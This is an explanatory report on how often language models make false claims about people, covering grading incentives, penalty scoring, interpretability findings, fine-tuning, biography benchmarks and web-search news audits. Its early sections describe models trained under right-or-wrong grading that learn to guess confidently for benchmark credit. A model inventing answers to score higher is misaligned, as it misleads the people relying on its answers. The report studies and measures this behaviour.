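Web text includes both the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and explanations of why it doesn't. A model trained on both can produce either answer, and post-training only has to make the correct one more probable. Kalai and colleagues list common misconceptions and conspiracy theories among the copied errors that post-training reduces.

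If the model's parameters contain nothing about the village councillor's birthplace, ratings and example answers about other people can't make the right town more probable than the wrong ones. Post-training can still teach the model either to say it doesn't know or to name a town anyway.

### Why guessing scores higher

Suppose a test asks for the birthdays of 365 people who are missing from the corpus. A model that guesses every time gets about one right, while a model that always replies "I don't know" gets none. Most benchmarks count only correct answers, so they would rank the guessing model higher despite its about 364 false birthdays. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, that abstaining is never the best reply under right-or-wrong grading, however uncertain the model is.

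They also examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In one of the nine, SWE-bench, models repair software, and a model that admits it can't find the fault gets the same zero as one that submits a useless repair. In the tenth, WildBench, a grading model rates replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. The grading guidelines give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, but 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors, so an invented answer may still score higher than "I don't know".

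Benchmarks influence a model's training indirectly. Developers look at benchmark scores when they choose training data and methods, and a change that makes a model abstain more often tends to lower its accuracy. The effect is more direct when post-training uses right-or-wrong grading. As Kalai and colleagues point out, such grading penalizes "I don't know" as much as an error, while each lucky guess makes the model slightly more likely to guess.

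This argument about incentives is convincing, but Kalai and colleagues did not train two models under different grading rules and compare them, so we don't know how much of a current model's guessing comes from the grading.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Some exams discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers, as India's JEE does and the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues propose the same for language models. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence above which the model should answer. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, the expected score for giving it is:

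p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 points on average, so the model should give it. An answer with a 70% chance loses 0.20 points on average, so the model should abstain. At exactly 75% the two choices are equal. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above 67%. The 2026 version has the correct figure.)

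| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 |

How confident a model should be before it answers depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Kalai and colleagues note that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the capacity limit of a lift.

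Researchers had used such penalties before, but mostly without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues want the rule stated in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. A test with a hidden penalty favours whichever model happens to be about as cautious as the people who wrote the test. They acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold. A model could learn to follow the stated rule in tests and still guess in ordinary conversation. The rule also does not account for hedged answers such as "possibly Templin".

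### Two models with similar accuracy

OpenAI illustrated the problem with SimpleQA, a benchmark by Wei and colleagues made up of short factual questions, such as which years the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. The first three rows of the table are figures that Kalai and colleagues published for two OpenAI models, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
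|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 54% | 76% |
| Score per 100 questions, penalty 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score per 100 questions, penalty 3 | −56 | −201 |

The older model, o4-mini, has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini would have scored higher under either penalty by never answering.

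Kalai and colleagues later repeated the comparison with and without a stated scoring rule. With no rule, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and it abstained on the rest. When the researchers added to each question that only correct answers counted and that the model should make its best guess, it abstained on 1.5%. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, and its error rate to 76.7%.

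GPT-5-mini therefore answered an extra 62% of the questions, and its accuracy rose by about six points. If its other answers were unchanged, only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, compared with 43% of the answers it had chosen to give before. So most of its abstentions had been sensible, though they earned no credit under ordinary accuracy.

The same paper tested a simple safeguard on four larger models from 2025. Each model answers every question twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

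| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed 30 errors and seven correct answers per hundred questions. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models. But when the question stated a penalty of 1, all four scored higher with the check.

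Without the check, the models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. They answered too many questions despite being told the penalty, which means they were overconfident.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A model can decline to answer at the right moments only if it has some internal signal of what it has learned. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers traced how the model's features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts) affect one another and the answer.

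Researchers found that the model they studied declines by default because features that lead to a reply like "I can't answer that" are active from the start. If the question names someone about whom the model has learned a lot, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress them and the model answers. An unknown name, such as Michael Batkin, doesn't suppress them, so the model says that it lacks the information. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model quite consistently said that Batkin plays chess.

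This arrangement fails when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the requested fact. Recognizing the name suppresses the refusal, and the model then gives a plausible answer. For example, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous AI paper he did not write. The known-name features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked about a less well-known researcher.

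A model may therefore be more likely to invent facts about a moderately well-known person than about a complete unknown. If hundreds of pages mention a village councillor's votes but none gives a birthplace, the model may recognise the name and make up a birthplace.

Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short questions. The researchers also had to change the features' activity by much more than its normal level to get clear effects, so other mechanisms probably contribute.

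Earlier research had found similar signals in models from two other developers. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched the model's internal activity for features that separated the two groups.

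In the smaller Gemma model, one feature was active for "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another was active for "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features distinguished known names from unknown ones in all four categories. For 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, the "unknown" features were active more often and the "known" features less often, as expected.

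The researchers found these features in the base model, before any training to decline, and then altered them in the chat version, which Google had trained partly on examples of refusals. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown items, and could make it refuse a question about a famous player. Removing the feature made refusals much rarer. Post-training thus seems to have linked a signal already in the base model to refusal. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

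The "unknown" feature also seems to interfere with recalling facts. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened it, later parts of the model drew less information from the name, even for a known player.

Recognising a name is different from knowing a particular fact. To find a sign of the latter, the researchers looked for a feature that differed between right and wrong answers when a chat model had not refused. The best one in a small Gemma model scored 0.73, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It is useful as a warning, but it would miss many errors or flag many correct answers.

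A model can also have such a signal and answer anyway. *Abstention geometry: knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has an internal representation of whether a question has an answer, but that this representation is separate from the model's tendency to abstain. The Gemma models leaned towards "yes" when asked directly whether they were sure they knew an item, even if the item was unknown.

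### Fine-tuning on correct facts

Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, can increase its errors even when the examples are correct. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) showed that fine-tuning a model on facts that were new to it could at first lower its hallucination rate but later raise it, as Kalai and colleagues summarise the result.

The new facts were correct. A likely explanation is that when training examples repeatedly give precise answers about people the model has little information on, the model learns to give precise answers about such people in general, including those it has no facts on.

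*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested this idea on long answers, using three models with about 7 billion parameters and three kinds of text: biographies, plots of books and films, and definitions of medical terms. Some versions of each model learned from Wikipedia text. Others learned from the model's own writing, after software had split it into single claims and removed some.

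The software had two main ways of choosing claims. It kept either the claims that Wikipedia supported or those that a probe, a simple classifier, predicted were true using the model's internal activity. The second method keeps some false claims that fit what the model has learned. The researchers trained each version on about the same number of claims, because shorter answers tend to contain a larger share of correct claims. The table shows the results for one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, writing biographies of people who were not in the training examples.

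| Further training | Correct claims | Claims per answer | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia text, claims chosen by the probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Model's own text, claims chosen at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's own text, claims supported by Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's own text, claims chosen by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

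Training on the model's own text, filtered by the probe, produced the most accurate biographies, even though that text was less accurate than Wikipedia. The same method also worked best for the other two models. For plots, training on Wikipedia text lowered Llama 2's share of correct claims from 47.4% to 25.8%.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* attributes the difference mainly to unfamiliar facts in the Wikipedia text. Consistent with this, the probe generally helped most with the people and topics that appear least often in web text. The models' training corpora are not public, so the researchers estimated those frequencies from RedPajama.

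The extra training also reduced the number of correct claims. Before it, a Mistral biography contained about 19 correct claims and 44 wrong ones. Afterwards, it contained about eight correct claims and two or three wrong ones, and the model declined to write 29% of the biographies. Most people would prefer the later biographies, but someone who planned to check every claim might not. True claims missing from Wikipedia counted as wrong, so the accuracy of the original biographies was probably somewhat higher than 29.6%.

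This kind of training works only with what the model has already learned, so it can't supply the councillor's birthplace. It may also teach the model to decline more often when asked about groups of people the corpus covers poorly.

### Knowing more and guessing less

Jackson and colleagues' AA-Omniscience benchmark measures accuracy and guessing separately. At its launch in November 2025, it had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Jackson and colleagues reported that all but three models were then more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.1 Opus guessed less and so had the best net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong).

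Scores have risen a great deal since then, although version 1.1 of the benchmark, from October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first for both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). A year earlier, the best net scores were slightly above zero.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. On this benchmark, the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among replies that were not fully correct.

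Fable's two scores imply that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly (79 minus 67). Another 9% were abstentions or partially correct answers, so its hallucination rate by this definition was about 12/21, or 57%. Carbon answered at most about 4% of all questions wrongly, whatever its accuracy. But its net score was not among the top three, the lowest of which was 64, so it can't have answered much more than 65% correctly.

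Whether Fable or Carbon is better depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose Carbon answered 60% of the questions correctly, which would mean it answered 1.6% incorrectly. With a penalty of 1 point per error, Fable would lead by 67 to 58, but with a penalty of 3 points, Carbon would lead by 55 to 43.

Learning more facts can raise a model's hallucination rate, when the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 12 wrongly, and abstains on 28, its rate is 12/40, or 30%. If it then learns the answers to 19 of the questions on which it abstained, the rate rises to 12/21, or 57%, although the model makes as many errors as before and is more useful.

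A model that stores few facts can also have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest rate on the list, 8%, though it is tiny by current standards, with 1.7 billion parameters judging by its name. A model of that size can't store nearly as many facts as Fable, but it can learn to decline. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can simply decline, while one that has learned a little has to estimate whether it can answer correctly. A model with an 8% hallucination rate would still give more wrong answers than right ones if it answered only 5% of the questions correctly.

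## How accurate models are about people when answering from memory

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience mix questions about people with questions on many other subjects. A few tests deal only with people, and their results range from about one false claim in 27 to more than four in five claims without support. The tests differ in how famous the people were, what counted as an error and how old the models were, so the figures mean little without those details.

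### Biographies checked against Wikipedia

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed the method that most later tests of biographies follow. They chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages and gave each model the prompt "Tell me a bio of", followed by a name. The grading had three steps:

1. A program removed replies in which the model declined to write a biography.
2. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, split the remaining biographies into short claims, and people corrected the splits.
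3. Fact-checkers looked for each claim in the English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant.

FActScore is the share of claims in each biography that are supported, averaged across biographies. ChatGPT scored 58.3% and InstructGPT 42.5%. The other shares in the table are calculated from the published figures.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to write a biography | 0.5% | 14.2% |
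| Claims per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 |
| Supported | 42.5% | 58.3% |
| Not supported | 43.4% | 32.1% |
| Irrelevant | 14.1% | 9.7% |

Most of the irrelevant claims from these two models build on an earlier unsupported one. For example, one biography of Ylona Garcia listed a programme in which, as far as Wikipedia shows, she never appeared. The fact-checkers marked as irrelevant the claim that this programme is a TV show, although it is true. ChatGPT's error rate is 42% if irrelevant claims count as errors, as they do in FActScore, 32% if they don't, and 35% if they are left out of the total.

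In biographies written by models, claims near the end were less accurate than those near the start. Min and colleagues suggest that this is because biographies tend to open with facts that many pages mention, such as nationality and profession, and because an early mistake can lead to others.

Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so the researchers also built an automatic grader and used it to test 12 models on 500 new people. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar scores, but GPT-4 wrote 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT wrote 37. At the same error rate, a GPT-4 biography would contain about 60% more false claims and about 60% more true ones. Small open models did much worse. Among those with 7 billion parameters, Alpaca and Vicuna scored around 40% and StableLM scored 17%.

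### From the famous to the obscure

Min and colleagues sorted people into five bands of fame, measured by the number of times Wikipedia mentions a person or the number of views of the person's page, whichever was larger. The lowest band was for counts below 100 and the highest for counts of at least 100,000. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the least famous, as one would expect if models learn rare facts poorly.

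The overall score of 58.3% therefore depends heavily on the choice of people. The researchers sampled evenly from the five bands, so people hardly anyone looks up counted as much as celebrities. Someone who asked ChatGPT mainly about celebrities in 2023 would have seen a lower share of unsupported claims than the average, but still about one in five. The 80% and 16% figures are both rough because each band had only about 37 people.

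Even the least famous people in this test had Wikipedia pages. The village councillor probably has none, and so could not have been in the sample.

No one appears to have published a similar breakdown for biographies by a leading 2026 model. The gap between popular and obscure subjects may have narrowed, since GPT-5.4 was nearly as accurate about both in *Beyond Questions*, perhaps because it wrote less about the obscure ones. ChatGPT declined some requests in 2023, but the accuracy of the biographies it did write still fell steeply for more obscure people.

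### PersonQA

PersonQA is OpenAI's test of short questions about people. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a web page of test results, describes it as a dataset of questions and publicly available facts, and says the models answered without browsing the web. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hallucinations, so its questions are probably harder than those people usually ask. In April 2025, Willison could find no further details. It isn't clear how many questions the test has, or how well known the people in them are.

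OpenAI (2025) reported results for three models in its GPT-4.5 system card. Two months later, it added results for o3 and o4-mini in the system card for those models (OpenAI, 2025) and gave new figures for o1. The last two columns of the table are calculated.

| Model | Date of card | Right | "Hallucination rate" | No answer | Wrong, as a share of attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | February 2025 | 28% | 52% | 20% | 65% |
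| o1 | February 2025 | 55% | 20% | 25% | 27% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 78% | 19% | 3% | 20% |
| o1 | April 2025 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

The calculated columns assume that both published percentages are shares of all questions. OpenAI writes that PersonQA measures accuracy "on attempted answers", but if both figures were shares of attempted answers, they would add up to 100%. For o1, they add up to 63% in one card and 75% in the other. The assumption is also likely to be right because Kalai and colleagues divide by all questions when they report SimpleQA results.

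The two accuracy figures for o1 differ by eight percentage points. OpenAI notes that values may vary slightly between cards because it tests the latest version of each live model, but this difference is more than slight. A gap of that size between two models from different cards may therefore not mean much.

### How o3 was both right and wrong more often

In the April card, o3 gave more correct answers than o1 (59% against 47%) but also about twice as many wrong ones (33% against 16%). It could give more of both because it answered 92 of every 100 questions, while o1 answered 63. Per 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones.

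If o3 did as well as o1 on the questions o1 answered, it was right on about 41% of the additional questions it answered. Answering those questions raises its score only if the penalty for an error is less than about 0.7 of the credit for a correct answer. With one point for each correct answer and a penalty of one point for each error, o1 scores 31 and o3 scores 26.

OpenAI similarly explains that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes more accurate and more inaccurate claims. This explanation holds even if the hallucination rate is a share of attempted questions, since o1 would then have attempted 56% of the questions and o3 88%. It doesn't explain why o3 was so much readier to answer, and OpenAI wrote that more research was needed. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's results, the worst in the April card, to smaller models knowing less about the world.

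The same trade-off appeared in a 2026 model. Anthropic reported that, without web access, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained on factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

OpenAI seems to have dropped PersonQA from the cards for its main models. The hallucination sections of the GPT-5 card (August 2025) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) have no PersonQA results. The company may have kept the test on its safety evaluations hub, a web page, for longer. *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, a page of personal course notes, describes what seems to be a later version of the hub that still listed PersonQA.

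### GPT-5's biographies

OpenAI tested GPT-5 on biographies again, using the questions from FActScore but changing the grading. The model o3 listed every relevant claim in a biography, and a second run of o3 checked the claims in batches of ten, using web search, and marked each as true, false or unsure. The table gives the claim error rates from two OpenAI bar charts, one for models without browsing and one for models with it.

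| Model | Browsing off | Browsing on |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8% | 2.1% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% |
| gpt-5-main | 6.9% | not shown |
| GPT-4o | 5.6% | not shown |

These figures fit OpenAI's statement that gpt-5-thinking makes over five times fewer factual errors than o3 in both settings. Biographies were the hardest of the three tests in the charts. On the other two, which required detailed answers about concepts or objects, gpt-5-thinking had error rates of 1.1% and 1.4% without browsing.

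GPT-4o, an older model, had a lower error rate on biographies than gpt-5-main, even though it gave wrong answers to about half of the PersonQA questions. One likely reason is that a model writing a biography can leave facts out. It can write that someone is a French physicist without giving the date of birth, which a PersonQA question may ask for. Similarly, gpt-5-thinking-mini matched gpt-5-thinking on biographies, although it answered 22% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 55% for the larger model.

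A model can therefore achieve a low claim error rate by getting many facts right or by writing little. One that wrote three safe sentences about each person could do very well. Min and colleagues recommended publishing the number of claims per biography and the share of requests declined along with the score, but OpenAI's charts include neither.

Models have clearly improved since 2023, but ChatGPT's 42% that year and GPT-5's 3.7% come from different kinds of grading. The fact-checkers in 2023 accepted only what they could find in Wikipedia, and irrelevant claims lowered the score. OpenAI's grader could search the whole web and was told to list only relevant claims. It is safer to compare GPT-5 with o3, because OpenAI graded both the same way.

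### Missing results for 2026 models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published a comparable figure about people for their 2026 models. OpenAI's August 2026 card reports tests of GPT-5.6 on three kinds of difficult prompts: typical factual requests to ChatGPT, conversations that users had flagged for errors, and medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts do not show how often errors occur in ordinary use.

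The Next Web (2026) reported that the hallucination rate of GPT-6 Astra had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%. The article doesn't give the denominator, and nothing in it suggests that the questions were about people.

The closest figures from Anthropic are about general knowledge. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that without web search the model answered 60.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, was unsure on 12.9%, and got the remaining 27% wrong. It was therefore wrong on 31% of the questions it attempted. Anthropic wrote these questions to be difficult, so the error rate for everyday questions about well-known people is probably much lower.

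### One researcher, 33 biographies

*MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) tests models on its author's own life, which avoids the problem of finding a reliable reference. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, sent each model the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the incorrect facts in the reply. The paper's text reports 29 models, but its full table lists 33, ranging from GPT-3.5 to models released in late 2025.

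| Incorrect facts | Models |
|---|---|
| 0 | GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and eight others |
| 1–2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and two others |
| 4–5 | Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 3, GPT-3.5 and four others |
| 7 or more | GPT-4, o4-mini, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and three others |

Twenty of the 33 biographies had at least one error, an answer error rate of 61%. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 made no errors, but GPT-5.1 made two. Gemini 3 Pro made four, although the older Gemini 2.0 Flash made none.

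Many of the errors look like guesses. Monperrus wrote a thesis on model-driven software engineering, but four models each gave a different wrong topic: aspect-oriented programming, genetic algorithms, debugging and program analysis. If the models had copied a mistake from a widely read page, they would probably have given the same wrong topic. They did agree on a few other errors. Three models credited Monperrus with a prestigious European research grant, and two gave 1978 as the year of birth instead of 1981. These errors could come from a shared source or from similar guesses about what is typical for a professor.

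Monperrus counted the errors in each biography but not the claims, so the results don't give error rates, and the longest reply was eight times as long as the shortest. Five errors would be 14% of the claims in a biography with 35 claims, but half the claims in one with ten. The shortest reply came from GPT-5 nano, which made no errors. Six of the 13 models without errors used first-person wording such as "I don't have", which suggests that some avoided mistakes by withholding details. Monperrus left one model out of the ranking because it replied that no widely recognised person had that name.

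The bigger limitation is that the test uses one subject, one prompt and one reply per model. A model that happens to have learned Monperrus's university web page gets a perfect score, but may still do badly on another professor. Most people have no list of publications online, which weakens Monperrus's argument that the test represents questions about average individuals. Monperrus also has no known namesakes, which makes the task easier than it would be for someone called John Smith. The test will be hard to repeat because the paper prints the correct answers and future models may train on it.

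First-hand knowledge is still an advantage, because Monperrus could recognise errors that an outside fact-checker would probably have missed, such as crediting Monperrus with a program that only former students had written. Researchers could turn this into a useful benchmark by asking a few hundred people with different jobs and levels of fame to check their own biographies, and by counting all the claims.

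### Errors in the reference and the grading

Min and colleagues counted a claim as wrong if Wikipedia did not support it, so true facts missing from Wikipedia lowered the model's score. They searched the rest of the web for 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people. Three were true, including one that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir. If the same share of unsupported claims about the least famous group were true, ChatGPT's score there would rise from 16% to only about 24%. The sample is small, but facts missing from Wikipedia can't explain most of the drop.

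Wikipedia can also contradict itself, as Semnani and colleagues found on a larger scale. In its article on the Australian politician Tim Fischer, the main text gave 2009 as the year he became ambassador to the Holy See, while a table gave 2008. Min and colleagues had two people check a tenth of the biographies, and the two agreed on about nine in ten labels. Contradictions within Wikipedia accounted for only 5% of the disagreements. Many more came from facts open to interpretation. For instance, Wikipedia lists Gerhard Fischer as the inventor of a metal detector, but someone else had invented one about forty years earlier.

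Automatic graders also need a reference text to check claims against. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge its own claims without any Wikipedia text, it accepted 90.1% of them, whereas people had found support for 58.3%. With Wikipedia passages, it accepted 65.1%. The best automatic methods came within two percentage points of the human score, but they were less reliable on individual claims, partly because wrongly accepted claims cancelled out wrongly rejected ones in the overall score.

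Grader mistakes matter more now that error rates are low. Suppose a grader misses a fifth of all false claims and wrongly flags 2% of true ones. A model with a true error rate of 25% would be measured at 21.5%, which is tolerable. A model with a true error rate of 3% would be measured at 4.3%, and nearly half of the claims counted against it would be true. OpenAI looked at cases where people and its grader disagreed about ChatGPT conversations, and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than people did. This is encouraging, but the conversations were not biographies, so the result may not apply to them.

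The graders in MonperrusBench had an easier task because they received a list of known errors to look for, but they could not find errors missing from that list. Gemini 3 Pro found 87.5% of the listed errors and almost never raised a false alarm, although it had made four errors in its own biography of Monperrus. GPT-4o mini found only 34%.

### Missing facts and other languages

A biography can also mislead by leaving things out. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that would get a high FActScore because its facts are accurate, but that never explains how she returned to the line of succession after being excluded. *Beyond Precision* (2026) uses the same 183 people but also measures recall, the share of relevant facts that an answer includes, so a model can no longer get a good result just by writing less.

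Nearly all of these results are for English. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) compares English and Hindi biographies written by Qwen-3.5-4B, a small model, and reports that 41% of claims were correct in English and 27% in Hindi. The biographies contained about the same number of claims in each language (12.7 in English and 11.7 in Hindi), so the model did not compensate for its lower accuracy in Hindi by writing less. Further training on true and false Hindi statements about animals raised the Hindi figure to as much as 37%. Since those statements have little to do with biographies, the model probably already had some of the facts stored and got better at expressing them in Hindi, or at leaving out doubtful ones.

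The result also shows how much a model's size matters. Qwen-3.5-4B is much newer than the ChatGPT of 2023, yet more than half of its English claims about people were wrong. Many people run small models like this on their own computers, and they can't use GPT-5's results to judge how accurate those models will be.

### Whether "about fifteen percent wrong" fits

The closest rate to fifteen percent is o1's 16% on PersonQA. That is a share of all questions, including the 37% that o1 apparently did not answer. About 25% of the answers it gave were wrong, and the earlier card put its hallucination rate at 20%. GPT-4.5 is next at 19%. eWeek reported rates from 13% to 52% on OpenAI's hub, so some models were near fifteen percent, but the test was designed to produce errors.

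For biographies, no model in these tests had a claim error rate close to 15%. In 2023, ChatGPT's rate was about 20% even for the most famous people. In OpenAI's 2025 test, the GPT-5 models and GPT-4o had rates between 3.7% and 7.8%, while o3 and o4-mini had rates of 24.2% and 37.7%, respectively. OpenAI released o3 only four months before GPT-5, so release date alone doesn't determine the error rate.

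A leading model of late 2026 probably has an error rate below 15 percent when it writes about a celebrity, although this is a guess based on the 2025 results. The rate may be far higher for a small model, or for an obscure person whom the model agrees to describe.

An average error rate can mislead a user even when it is accurate. Suppose a model is wrong on 3% of its claims about famous people and 40% of its claims about obscure ones. If a third of the claims a user reads are about obscure people, about 15% of all the claims they read will be false. A user who applied that average to every answer would be too suspicious of answers about celebrities and far too trusting of answers about neighbours and local officials.

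## How accurate chatbots are about people and news when they search the web

In OpenAI's biography test, gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors when it could search the web than when it answered from memory. But an answer based on a search depends on the pages it finds, which may be outdated, invented or about something slightly different.

### Four steps from question to answer

Suppose someone asks who a country's finance minister is. A chatbot with search usually goes through four steps, and each can go wrong:

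1. The model turns the question into search terms. If the question contains a mistake, the search terms may contain it too.
2. A search engine returns a list of pages, and software selects a few of them. The right page may be missing from the list, or an old or fake page may rank above it.
3. The software adds text from those pages to the model's input, and the model looks for the fact there. It may pick out the deputy minister's name instead.
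4. The model writes the answer and attaches links. It may add details from memory that are on none of the pages, or link a sentence to a page that doesn't support it.

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined where chatbots' errors about news arise. For 14 days in February 2026, the researchers, most of them at Stanford University, collected articles from six regional BBC News services in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A model turned the articles into 2,100 multiple-choice questions about details such as a figure, a quotation or a place. Six chatbots answered every question with web search on, and 1,497 of their 12,600 answers were wrong. Three models then sorted the wrong answers by cause.

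| Cause | Share of wrong answers | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 38.8% | The search found nothing relevant, or too little |
| Source divergence | 32.7% | The search found a page on the same topic with different details |
| Answer formatting | 9.2% | The model had the right information, but the software could not score its reply |
| Inference override | 8.2% | The model answered from its own reasoning or memory despite what the page said |
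| Entity misbinding | 4.5% | The model attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place |
| Reading comprehension | 3.3% | The model had the right page and misread it |
| Temporal misalignment | 1.8% | The model confused dates or gave outdated information |
| Qualifier binding | 1.5% | The model dropped a word such as "proposed" |

Problems finding the right page accounted for 71.5% of the errors. Misreading the right page caused only 49 errors, or 0.4% of all answers. These shares are rough, because the three models that sorted the errors all agreed on only 54.5% of the cases.

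Some of the "source divergence" answers may not be false. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, describes a question about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%. A chatbot answered 10%, based on an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and got no credit. It had reported its source fairly, and someone who just wanted to know the share would have no reason to prefer the BBC's figure.

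None of the eight categories covers pages that were themselves false, so the audit can't measure how often a planted or mistaken page causes an error. BBC stories also make the test easier for chatbots, because other outlets usually report the same events.

### Accuracy on same-day news

Gemini 3 Flash chose the right option for 95.6% of the questions, Grok 4 for 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro for 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet for 90.4%, GPT-5 for 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini for 69.0%. All six now have successors.

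Much of this accuracy came from search. When Suzgun and colleagues turned search off for the English questions, accuracy fell from between 89% and 97% to between 51% and 61%. Random guessing would have scored 20%. Grok 4 went from about one error to 12 in each day's 25 questions.

On one day's questions in April, the chatbots averaged 86.9% accuracy when given five options to choose from and about 71% without them. The smallest drops were 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and 13 for Grok 4. The lower scores are closer to what users would see, because people who type a question into a chatbot don't give it options.

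Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, with an average accuracy of 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but their searches often led to English pages with different details, and they linked to the English Wikipedia more than to any Hindi news outlet. Some of the gap may be due to the test itself. All the searches ran from servers in the United States, where search engines may favour English pages, and the BBC's Hindi service covers more local news, which was harder in every language.

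The ranking of the chatbots may also partly reflect their access to BBC articles. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site, and the companies seem to follow those restrictions to different degrees. Grok 4 linked to the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. A chatbot that can't open the original article has to find the same detail elsewhere. Claude still got nine in ten questions right without linking to the BBC, so the restriction can't be the whole reason for GPT-5's lower score.

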